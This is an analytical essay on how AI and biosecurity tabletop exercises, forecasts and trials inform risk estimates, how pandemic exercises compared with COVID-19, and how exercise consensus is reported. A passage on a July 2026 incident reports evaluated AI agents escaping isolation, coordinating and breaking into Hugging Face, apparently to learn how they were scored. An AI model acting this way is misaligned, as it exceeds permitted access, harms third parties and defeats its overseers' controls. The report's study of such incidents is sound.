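Adding detail can also make a story seem more likely, even though two events together can never be more likely than either one alone. In a 1983 article, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported testing 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average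 estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

The same thing happened with 245 Canadian undergraduates. Their average estimate was 2.2% for a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

Both results are open to a reasonable objection. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. An analyst who had not considered an invasion of Poland might learn from the question one way that relations could break down. On this view, the analysts who saw the longer version were better informed, and the others had failed to imagine that possibility.

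That cannot explain another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which each person saw both statements. They asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% wrongly chose the second. The error rate fell to 29% when the age belonged to an unrelated man, which suggests that the causal connection between age and heart attacks made the longer statement attractive. Scenario authors spend weeks strengthening causal connections like this one.

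The wording of the question can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked a group of students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65% gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. Another group estimated how many men in a sample of 100 fit each description, and only 25% made the same error. An organiser can use this approach by asking, "Out of 100 extremist groups that try this, how many get the materials? How many of those produce a working virus?"

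Experts who think through many scenarios instead of one can make a different mistake, which is to give the possible outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Econlib (2006), an economics website, summarises experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked political experts to work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. The experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

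At least part of that increase must be an error, since only one of the outcomes could happen. Experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not occur, so their accuracy fell. Open-minded experts who specialised in the subject were the most affected. This is a problem for exercise organisers, because these are the people they want to invite.

The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the 158%. Experts who had raised the chance of a break-up looked worse because Canada stayed together, but they might have looked far-sighted if Quebec had left. Two topics are also too few to show that thinking in scenarios generally makes forecasts worse.

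### When a higher estimate is a correction

Participants may arrive with estimates that are too low. An official who has never considered an attack by an AI agent with its own bank account may put the chance of one near zero because nothing like it has happened. If the exercise raises that estimate to 1%, it may have corrected a mistake. The psychological experiments show that imagining an event can inflate people's estimates of its likelihood, but they don't show the right estimate for an unfamiliar danger.

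Organisers can partly separate the effect of new facts from the effect of vividness. Before the briefing, each participant privately estimates the probability of the event and of a few alternatives within a fixed period, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Participants do this again at the end and a month later, and note which fact changed their minds. Suppose an official moves from 1% to 5% after learning that retailers already let AI agents rent computers without human approval. Others can check that fact and judge whether it justifies the change. If the official can only say that the session was alarming, or returns to 1% after a month, the rise probably came from vividness.

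It also helps to ask participants about a danger that the scenario never mentions, such as a large earthquake. If their estimates for the earthquake rise as much as those for the rogue agent, the session has probably made them more pessimistic in general. Organisers still need evidence from outside the exercise to estimate the true probability.

### What forecasting panels add

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its panels give numerical forecasts of defined events, so readers can compare the forecasts and, if the deadline is close enough, check them against what happened.

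The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey carried out in May and June 2026. It asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. The median expert's answers depended strongly on how fast AI progressed:

| Progress of AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
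|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Splitting the question this way separates disagreement about how dangerous very capable AI would be from disagreement about when it will arrive. People can agree on the danger and still disagree about the timing. Exercises usually mix the two together, and most simply assume the timing as part of the scenario.

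The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. "An AI disaster is plausible" could describe either this event or the loss of a tenth of humanity. The Munich scenario falls between the two, with 60 million deaths, or under 1% of the world's population. Forecasters most often expected the smaller disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, so the 62% is weak evidence about the risk of bioterrorism.

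In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, another panel of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The question was about the year 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

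These figures are still opinions. Nobody can tell within a few years whether a forecast of a rare catastrophe was accurate, and everyone on the panel may have the same gaps in knowledge. The best check is to ask the same people to forecast something with an outcome that will soon be known, which a laboratory trial in 2025 made possible.

### A trial with 153 novices

The trial tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work, which is one step on a path from AI to a biological attack. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models' biological safety filters were off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks,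 and staff gave them no technical guidance.

The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, which was not a significant difference.

With so few successes, the result is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval for the models' effect on the success rate runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. Given the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

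Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. More people in the language-model group than in the internet group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so the estimate is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a settled result.

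The Munich scenario involved trained virologists using specialised design tools, so the trial does not refute it. The trial is more relevant to the Munich participants' prediction that language models could lower the barriers for beginners. Those participants also named physical materials and hands-on skill as remaining obstacles. The trial supplied the materials, so it can't show whether AI helps people obtain them. It offers some support for the point about skill, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

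Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the result:

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although they knew most about the work. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this doesn't prove that specialists are bad at such forecasts. But it does give organisers a reason not to treat a specialist's feeling that a step is easy as a measurement, since the specialist may have forgotten how hard the work was at the beginning.

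Before the results came out, the median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Of the 65 people who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The answers also moved closer together, after the middle half had initially ranged from 0.005% to 1%. This may be partly because the forecasters saw one another's forecasts.

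#### What newer models change

The trial began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old. Its result is therefore a baseline for what beginners could do with mid-2025 models and a poor guide to what they could do today. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate even for mid-2025, partly because better tools and interfaces could help people get more out of the same models.

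Better models would probably remove some obstacles sooner than others. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents, but newer models trained on biological data make fewer such mistakes. Lab technique may improve more slowly, because people learn it by watching and practising.

AI has already changed written planning. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic published in 2026, 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans, and access to AI raised average scores from 0.37 to 0.64 out of 1. Even the best plans were not fully viable. Because the participants were experts working on paper, the result can't replace a new trial with beginners in a laboratory.

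After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of a group using language models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures are close to the 2025 result and may be too low. Parry and colleagues point out that AI has improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected. But the same forecasters overestimated how much the 2025 models would help, so they may also assume too readily that a model with high test scores will help a beginner. An organiser writing a scenario in late 2026 should treat the size of the uplift as unknown and try more than one value.

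### Randomly assigning groups to scenarios

Random assignment can also make an exercise more informative. In experimental wargaming, organisers randomly assign groups to versions of a scenario that differ in one respect and compare what the groups decide. This prevents organisers from giving one version to their most cautious officials and another to their boldest, and with enough groups, remaining differences in personality and expertise should roughly balance out.

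Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used a related design in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), in which 580 players played through a crisis between fictional nuclear powers. The versions differed in whether the players' own nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability and whether they had a way to hack the rival's. Knowing about a vulnerability did not create a rush to use nuclear weapons first, but having a way to hack the rival encouraged more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. The researchers call the design quasi-experimental, so its causal conclusions need a little more caution than those of a fully randomised trial.

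Unlike open discussion, this kind of study can support a causal claim about decisions in a game, such as "giving these players a cyberweapon made them more aggressive". Such a study doesn't show how often nuclear crises happen, and leaders might behave differently when the missiles are real.

Suppose that in Robot Insurgency, RAND had randomly chosen four of eight groups to be told that China was behind the attack, and told the other four that a rogue AI was. If all four rogue-AI groups then wanted to cooperate with China and none of the others did, chance would be a poor explanation, because the probability that the four groups favouring cooperation all received the same version by chance is 2/70, or about 3%.

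Smaller differences require far more groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 80% in the share of groups that cooperate, organisers would need about 39 groups per version, or roughly 1,000 participants across both versions with 13 people in each group. Participants should not be counted as separate observations, because people who have spent two hours arguing with one another no longer give independent answers.

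Organisers could instead give individuals different briefings at random and have them write down a decision before any discussion. By the same calculation, this design needs only 78 people. It would measure only individuals' first reactions, but the group could still meet afterwards, and the organisers would see how far discussion changed those reactions.

### Using an exercise in a risk model

A risk model combines a description of how harm could happen with estimates of how likely and how serious it would be. In one common form, the event tree, the analyst starts with an initial failure, adds a branch for each later success or failure, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the large-scale use of this method to a study of American nuclear reactors published in 1975. The method works best when engineers can list the possible failures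 in advance, which is difficult for AI systems that people use for almost anything.

Exercises can help with that list. When the lawyer in the ministry's exercise says that the company would want a request from someone senior, the analyst learns that the tree needs a branch for whether anyone senior makes that request. Repeated or experimental runs might also inform the probabilities on the human branches, such as whether officials agree on a shutdown within six hours, but they can't supply the probability of the initial failure.

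Here is an invented event tree for the ministry. An AI agent gets out of control in the payment system with a probability of 1% a year. A bank notices in time in 80% of cases. Without a playbook, officials then manage a shutdown half the time, and with one, 90% of the time. The annual probability of a serious failure is:

- without the playbook, 1% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6%
- with the playbook, 1% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28%

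The playbook cuts the risk by about half. It would still do so if the initial failure were a hundred times rarer, but the risk would then fall from 0.006% to 0.0028%. An exercise that gave reliable figures for the human branches could therefore help the ministry decide which of two playbooks is better. To decide whether either is worth ten million pounds, the ministry also needs the probability of the initial failure, which has to come from tests of real agents, records of incidents or forecasts.

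A Bayesian network is more flexible than an event tree. It represents how the probability of each event depends on others, and analysts can update it when new evidence arrives. The panel that predicted the laboratory trial informally estimated one such link. Its median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3% if a repeat of the trial found that 5% of beginners succeeded with language models, 0.7% if 25% succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% succeeded. A new trial could thus change the risk estimate in a way that people had committed to beforehand. The link is still a judgement, and people do not always update as they say they will.

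*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a fuller model based on historical cases, expert estimates and forecasts. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. In the model, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. This adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths for each additional epidemic (12,000 / 0.0085).

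Readers can question each part of that chain separately. The laboratory trial provides some evidence about the 10%, although its tasks were simpler than making influenza and its participants were mostly undergraduates. A tabletop exercise can inform the 1.4 million estimate, because the toll depends partly on how quickly governments act, but only if the organisers let participants' decisions change the number of deaths. The Munich design did not allow this.

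## How exercises compare with what later happened

Public health is the best field for comparing exercises with real events, because organisers ran many pandemic exercises before COVID-19 and published reports on them. There is much less evidence for AI, but the fictional dates of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario and of the first two turns in NTI's pandemic scenario have now passed.

### Seventeen European exercises and COVID-19

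*Assessing public health preparedness and response in the European Union* (Utheim, Gawad and colleagues, 2023) covers 17 exercises that the European Commission organised between 2005 and 2018, along with two reviews from the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Twelve of the exercises were tabletop or otherwise discussion-based, and the scenarios ranged from smallpox to contaminated milk powder. The 19 reports made 357 recommendations. Utheim and colleagues found similar recommendations among these for eight of the ten early lessons that the Commission drew from COVID-19.

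The Commission's first lesson was that Europe needed stronger disease surveillance and more comparable data. Exercise reports had already made similar recommendations in 2005, 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2018.

Eight out of ten is weaker evidence of foresight than it sounds, because many of the lessons are so general that almost any large emergency would teach them, such as "Preparedness needs constant investment, scrutiny and review". Another lesson was that clear, coordinated scientific advice helps policymakers, and one of the matching recommendations came from a 2011 exercise about hydrofluoric acid leaking on a ferry.

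A list of 357 recommendations could also easily match most of the ten lessons by coincidence. If each recommendation had a 0.5% chance of resembling a given lesson by coincidence, the chance that at least one of the 357 did would be 83% (1 − 0.995³⁵⁷). About eight of the ten lessons would then have a match even if the organisers had no foresight. The 0.5% is invented, and the calculation treats the recommendations as independent, although many repeat one another.

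Utheim and colleagues also started with the ten lessons and looked for earlier warnings that matched them. They did not count how many of the 357 warnings did not come true, so an organiser who had warned of everything would have matched all ten lessons. The Commission both organised the exercises and wrote the lessons, which makes similar wording more likely. A stronger test would add ten lessons from an unrelated emergency, such as a flood, and ask outside readers to look for matches to all twenty. If the flood lessons matched nearly as often, the original result would be very weak evidence of foresight.

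In *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, Copper, Mayigane and colleagues (2020) found that the main problems in reports from 2016 to 2019, including weak coordination and poor infection control, were also among the main problems of COVID-19. These categories are as broad as the Commission's lessons, so the comparison has the same limitation.

The more specific recommendations are better evidence. The European reports contain 29 recommendations to clarify the roles of EU agencies, most often the Commission itself or its health department. Participants had seen confusion about these roles among the people who would have to manage a real pandemic.

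Such problems could persist because only 6 of the 19 reports named who should follow up each recommendation, and none included or led to an action plan. The teams that ran the exercises had no authority to write one. This makes foresight harder to score, because a warning is more likely to come true if everybody ignores it and may look like a false alarm if somebody fixes the problem.

### The right virus or the right problems

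In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners ran Event 201, an exercise in which a new coronavirus kills 65 million people in 18 months. Two months later, China reported the first cases of COVID-19, and people asked whether the organisers had predicted it. The Center replied in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) that the exercise was not a prediction and that the inputs to its model did not resemble the real virus.

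The coincidence is less striking when one considers how many other exercises took place. For GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), auditors at the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, counted 74 exercises on biological threats that federal agencies ran together between 2009 and 2019. The agencies described the scenario for 71 of them:

| Type of scenario | Exercises |
|---|---|
| Deliberate attack on people | 24 |
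| Natural influenza | 22 |
| Another natural human disease | 13 |
| Disease of animals or plants | 12 |

If COVID-19 had a natural origin, it belongs in the third row, which contains 18% of the exercises. When organisers try dozens of scenarios, one is quite likely to resemble the next crisis, and people remember that one.

Crimson Contagion exposed some of the problems that later arose in the US response to COVID-19, though it simulated a different virus. The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the exercise in August 2019, with a bird flu that spreads between people. The after-action report found that federal agencies were unsure of their roles in a pandemic, and that states didn't know which channels to use for requesting and reporting information. When GAO asked officials in ten states about the early response to COVID-19, officials in eight described poor coordination between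 emergency managers and public health staff, and officials in all ten described problems with information.

This was more useful than guessing the type of virus because it concerned a gap in particular agencies' written plans. But there was little time to close the gap. The health department later told auditors that it had not addressed the findings because it was busy responding to COVID-19. The exercise may have helped some participants more directly. In CNA's podcast *How New Mexico prepared for COVID 19*, two people involved in the state's response discuss how the exercise's lessons shaped it. Comparing New Mexico with similar states that did not take part would be stronger evidence.

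Crimson Contagion also left out important parts of the real crisis. The health department had never practised bringing citizens home during a pandemic. When the first flight from Wuhan reached its quarantine facility, the department's agencies were confused about who was in charge. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent laboratories test kits that didn't work. Kelly Wroblewski of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, who had taken part in Crimson Contagion, said that simulations often overlooked laboratory testing, according to Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*.

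Britain's Exercise Cygnus has a similarly mixed record. More than 950 people took part over three days in October 2016, and the organisers concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Participants also saw how much help social care would need if hospitals moved patients into care homes. But the scenario started in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the disease early. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, no exercise in any of the four nations had tested mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns.

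Some of the missing ideas had come up eight months earlier in Exercise Alice, which was about an outbreak of the coronavirus MERS. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, and one of the 12 actions they agreed was to compare the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. No one in the department or the public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow an outbreak of a new disease as large as the one in Cygnus. The association representing local councils learned of Alice only in 2022, and its chief executive said that knowing about quarantine would have changed local planning. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus, the better-known exercise, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*.

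A narrow set of exercises might even make officials less prepared. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, a research agenda on global catastrophic risks, suggests that years of influenza exercises may have led decision-makers to expect influenza, so that a different virus caught them off guard. This hypothesis would be hard to test, because officials who had never practised at all might have done worse.

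Most of the American exercises also assumed that leaders would want to respond. Confusion was common in pandemic simulations, but Scientific American reports that none explored a White House that sidelined its own public health agency. Stern's *What The Pandemic Simulations Missed* adds that organisers underestimated the importance of masks, the speed of vaccine development and the political backlash against masks and vaccines. They also did not anticipate how the virus would keep evolving or how long the crisis would last.

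People who set aside a day for an exercise usually try to solve the problem they are given. Exercises are therefore good at finding obstacles for someone who wants to act, such as a missing legal power, but they rarely show what happens when someone powerful doesn't want to act. AI exercises have the same weakness. RAND's participants advise a president whom nobody plays, and an expert confirms in the second turn that rogue AI agents are responsible. Organisers could give one participant a reason to distrust that briefing. After COVID-19, the Johns Hopkins center ran a similar kind of exercise that took account of governments' attitudes to expert advice.

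Overall, the pandemic exercises were better at showing how institutions would respond than at anticipating the pandemic. They showed this only for the parts of the response they rehearsed.

### AI exercises and the events of 2026

RAND set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 and early 2026. Nothing like its central event, a worldwide attack by AI agents on robots, power and water systems, happened in that period. NTI set the first turn of its pandemic scenario on 15 July 2026, and no engineered pandemic appeared that summer either.

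Neither organiser predicted that the event would happen on that date, so these are not failed forecasts. The absence of the event is also very weak evidence about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute panel gave two estimates of the annual chance of a large human-caused epidemic, 0.3% and 1.5%. The probability of a year without one is 99.7% under the first estimate and 98.5% under the second, so one such year hardly favours either. It would take about 250 years without such an epidemic to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

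#### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident similar to Robot Insurgency, but much smaller, occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack.

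RAND's team had therefore chosen a real type of danger. But Smith and colleagues explain that they chose loss of control partly because people already regularly discussed it as a national security risk. Most of the credit for foresight belongs to those people.

The details were very different. In RAND's second turn, the rogue AI doesn't communicate and has no known motive, and participants wanted to understand its psychology better. At Hugging Face, the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored. Someone who imagines a rogue AI as a foreign enemy is unlikely to think of that motive.

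The exercise and the real incident also involved different institutions. RAND's groups acted as the president's security advisers and considered options as severe as electromagnetic pulse weapons. The public response to the real incident included an investigation by METR and a lawsuit by California, reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). RAND's format has no role for a state attorney general. However, the participants were right that the government might depend on AI companies for expertise and information.

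#### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

In autumn 2026 the attackers were mostly people using AI. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacks since September (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month (*Double Trouble*, Nippon.com, November 2026). It is unclear how many of these breaches involved AI.

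Robot Insurgency involves one enormous attack, while the real problem was many ordinary ones. The British agency said that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. This supports the participants' "no-regret" recommendation to strengthen cyberdefences whoever the attacker is. It gives less support to the argument, made by at least some participants in every group, that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences.

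RAND's European exercise, which involved criminals and a freely downloadable model, was closer to these events. The British agency described attackers who used either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The European scenario also required less foresight, because it differed less from what criminals were already doing.

#### The November outages

In November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, and grounded flights across the United States for hours. The outages drew attention to AI, and conspiracy theories spread online. But the Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that malicious actors had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). Here & Now's *What's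 going on with all the tech outages?* (2026) also reported no evidence of cyberattacks.

ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that officials later blamed the outages on the push to fix software vulnerabilities. AI may have contributed indirectly, because AI tools are finding more flaws and organisations are hurrying to patch them. A hurried patch can break something else. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also list a real cyberattack in the same period, on an unclassified CIA system.

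Robot Insurgency left out the most important question of that week, whether anyone had attacked at all. RAND's participants knew from the first briefing that they faced a cyberattack, and argued only about who was behind it. A government that practises only this version may look for an enemy when the cause is a bad software update. The organisers could add a run in which the failures are accidental, without warning participants of that possibility.

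The two groups that discussed the public did better. The messaging plan they wanted would have been useful in November, even though the scenario's attack never happened.

### Recording expectations beforehand

All these comparisons with 2026 have the same flaw as the European study. Anyone who knows what happened can search a scenario for something similar and call it foresight. Organisers can avoid this by listing their predictions before the first run, updating the list after the last one, and giving dated copies of both versions to someone outside the project. The differences between the two versions show how the exercise changed their predictions.

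Each expectation needs a deadline or a triggering event, a probability and a rule for deciding whether it came true. For example, an outsider can check "Within 48 hours, two government bodies will publicly give different causes", but "Coordination will be difficult" is too vague because almost any crisis would confirm it.

The triggering event should be much smaller than the catastrophe in the scenario. The finance ministry may never face a rogue AI agent in the payment system, but card payments will probably fail again, and the ministry can then check whether officials disagree about who may order a shutdown. The answer may not apply in a larger crisis, because more senior people would be involved.

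The ministry also needs a comparison group of similar officials who did not take part, and who give their own probabilities. Otherwise it can't tell whether the exercise taught participants anything or whether everyone in the building already knew it. Here is an invented record for the next payment failure that lasts more than six hours:

| Expectation | Participants | Other officials | Did it happen? |
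|---|---|---|---|
| Two public bodies give different causes | 70% | 50% | Yes |
| Officials disagree about who can order a shutdown | 90% | 40% | Yes |
| The failure spreads to another country | 60% | 30% | No |
| An AI agent caused it | 40% | 10% | No |

The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. Across all four expectations, participants score about 0.16 and the other officials about 0.18, so the exercise seems to have made little difference.

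The result changes a lot when the two kinds of expectation are scored separately. Participants did better than the others on how institutions respond (the first two rows), scoring 0.05 against about 0.31, but worse on the event itself (the last two rows), scoring 0.26 against 0.05. In this example, the exercise taught people a lot about their government but made them too ready to believe the scenario. Four expectations are far too few to support a conclusion, and a ministry would need dozens, spread over several incidents.

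The ministry should also record what it fixed. If it settles who can order a shutdown, officials may no longer disagree about it when payments next fail, and the participants' 90% forecast of a disagreement will look bad. The judge should score that forecast separately, because the fix may have prevented the disagreement.

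## Turning discussion into a statement of consensus

Suppose the finance ministry's after-action report contains the sentence "Participants agreed that the government needs a power to shut down AI agents." The cloud company's lawyer nodded at this with a court order in mind, while the cyber agency's official was thinking of a phone call from a duty officer. Two people said nothing because they wanted the session to end. Someone reading the sentence a year later will probably assume that ten experts voted for the same thing.

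Organisers can publish an agreement in four forms, and each supports a different conclusion:

| Text | What a reader can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | The people named publicly support these words | How many others refused to sign |
| Negotiated group report | The group accepted the text under its own rules | Whether each member believes every sentence |
| Survey result with a stated threshold | At least that share of respondents gave the same or a similar answer | Whether other experts would answer in the same way |
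| Authors' summary | The authors understood the discussion this way | How many people held each view, and whether they would accept the wording |

Most reports of AI exercises, such as RAND's European exercises, are authors' summaries. Shamir and colleagues had 15 to 20 senior officials in each session, so "most officials" could mean anywhere from eight to 19 people.

### Signed statements

No signed statement on AI risk appears to have come directly from a tabletop exercise. The closest examples come from forums and scientific meetings. In July 2026, for instance, Nobel laureates, other scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican and warned that AI was eroding human control over nuclear weapons, according to Diaz-Maurin (2026) in *AI for peace*.

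The statement with the closest links to an exercise is NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which has 43 signatures. It warns that AI could make biological attacks easier and more harmful. Three of the 14 participants in NTI's Munich exercise signed it, as did three of the four people who wrote the Munich report. But NTI developed the text with the AIxBio Global Forum, its platform for scientists, companies and policymakers, and doesn't present it as a result of the exercise.

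The statement has 43 signatures, but nobody outside NTI knows how many people read it and decided against signing. NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, which announced the statement, counted "more than 35" experts and invited others to add their names. The announcement also contains recommendations, such as asking research funders to consider biosecurity when they award grants, but these are NTI's own, and the signatories did not sign them.

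Shorter texts are easier to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a single 22-word sentence, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who put that risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. The statement shows a minister that many experts take the danger seriously, but not what they want done.

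The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from several countries, has produced more specific texts. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks states for emergency preparedness and independent audits, among other things. The text printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves autonomously. Scientists who sign that text commit themselves to a position that others can criticize.

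Even then, a missing name is hard to interpret. The member list in IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* shows Geoffrey Hinton as a signatory of the Beijing and Venice statements but not the Oxford one. He may have disagreed with the Oxford text, missed the meeting or never been invited.

Publishing the number of people who could have signed solves much of this problem. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final commitment, according to ThePrint, so readers know that 50 did not. Exercise organisers could easily do the same because they know who attended.

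### What the Munich participants agreed on

NTI came close to holding a vote in Munich. In the last turn, participants considered six kinds of measure for preventing the misuse of biological design tools. They judged how effective and feasible each would be and how much it might hold back useful science. They then recommended adopting it, rejecting it or exploring it further. Severance and colleagues describe the results in words:

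| Measure | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Cost to science | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access: users must show that they have a legitimate purpose | Moderate to high | Feasible | Unlikely, if done properly | Most promising |
| Incentives, such as grants that depend on biosecurity | Possibly strongest at national level | Not given | Low | Supported |
| Built-in screening of what the tools produce | Medium to high | Medium | Not given | Valuable but limited, according to "most" |
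| Norms, such as codes of conduct | Doubtful against determined attackers | Relatively easy | Not given | Debated |
| Punitive measures, such as prosecution or sanctions | Disputed | Doubtful between countries | Not given | Sharply divided |
| Controls on training data | Disputed | Low | Potentially high | "Most" would reject them or explore them only in very limited contexts |

If all 14 participants answered for all six measures, they made 84 recommendations, but the report gives no counts for any measure. "Most" of 14 people could be eight or 13, and a government would probably treat those results differently. The report also doesn't show how many of the "most" who opposed data controls wanted to reject them rather than explore them in a limited form.

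Managed access probably did rank highest, since the report describes it favourably on every criterion. But participants attached a condition to their view that it was unlikely to hold back science: "if properly implemented". Almost any policy would look better under that condition. The order of the measures in the middle of the table is much less certain.

The low rating for data controls has a more serious problem, which is that participants seem to have rejected a different measure from the one in the report. Severance and colleagues define the measure as covering data that is not yet public or not yet generated. Participants called it unfeasible because huge amounts of biological data are already in public databases, and they hardly discussed private or future data.

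The report uses the word "consensus" without defining what counts as one. Participants "reached consensus" that AI-related biological risks need immediate action, and the best support for this is that no participant favoured a "wait and see" approach. There was also "strong consensus" on the value of norms set by the scientific community, yet several participants warned that codes of conduct, one kind of norm, can become "security theater". The two positions are compatible, since a norm can be useful without stopping a terrorist, but a reader who sees only the word "consensus" will miss these participants' doubts about codes of conduct.

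The word "several" can also hide who held a view. Several participants cited the DNA synthesis industry as a model of self-regulation, and two of the 14 worked for Twist Bioscience, a DNA synthesis company. The point may be right, but it is stronger if it came from five people in other fields than from those two and a colleague.

NTI could have fixed most of this with one line per measure, such as "managed access: 10 adopt, 3 explore, 1 reject" (invented numbers). Its report does state that the recommendations are the authors' own and may not reflect participants' views. IAP's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, a summary of a 2016 roundtable, states more broadly that its views are the authors' and not necessarily the participants' consensus. That wording would suit the findings of most exercises as well as their recommendations.

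### What it means to accept a report

A group can go further than the Munich participants and approve the text itself. In February 2024, 38 people from 32 countries did this in Trieste, Italy, while simulating a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. The convention has no such body. The event involved no fictional crisis, so it was closer to a rehearsal than a tabletop exercise, but its method of producing a report would work for either.

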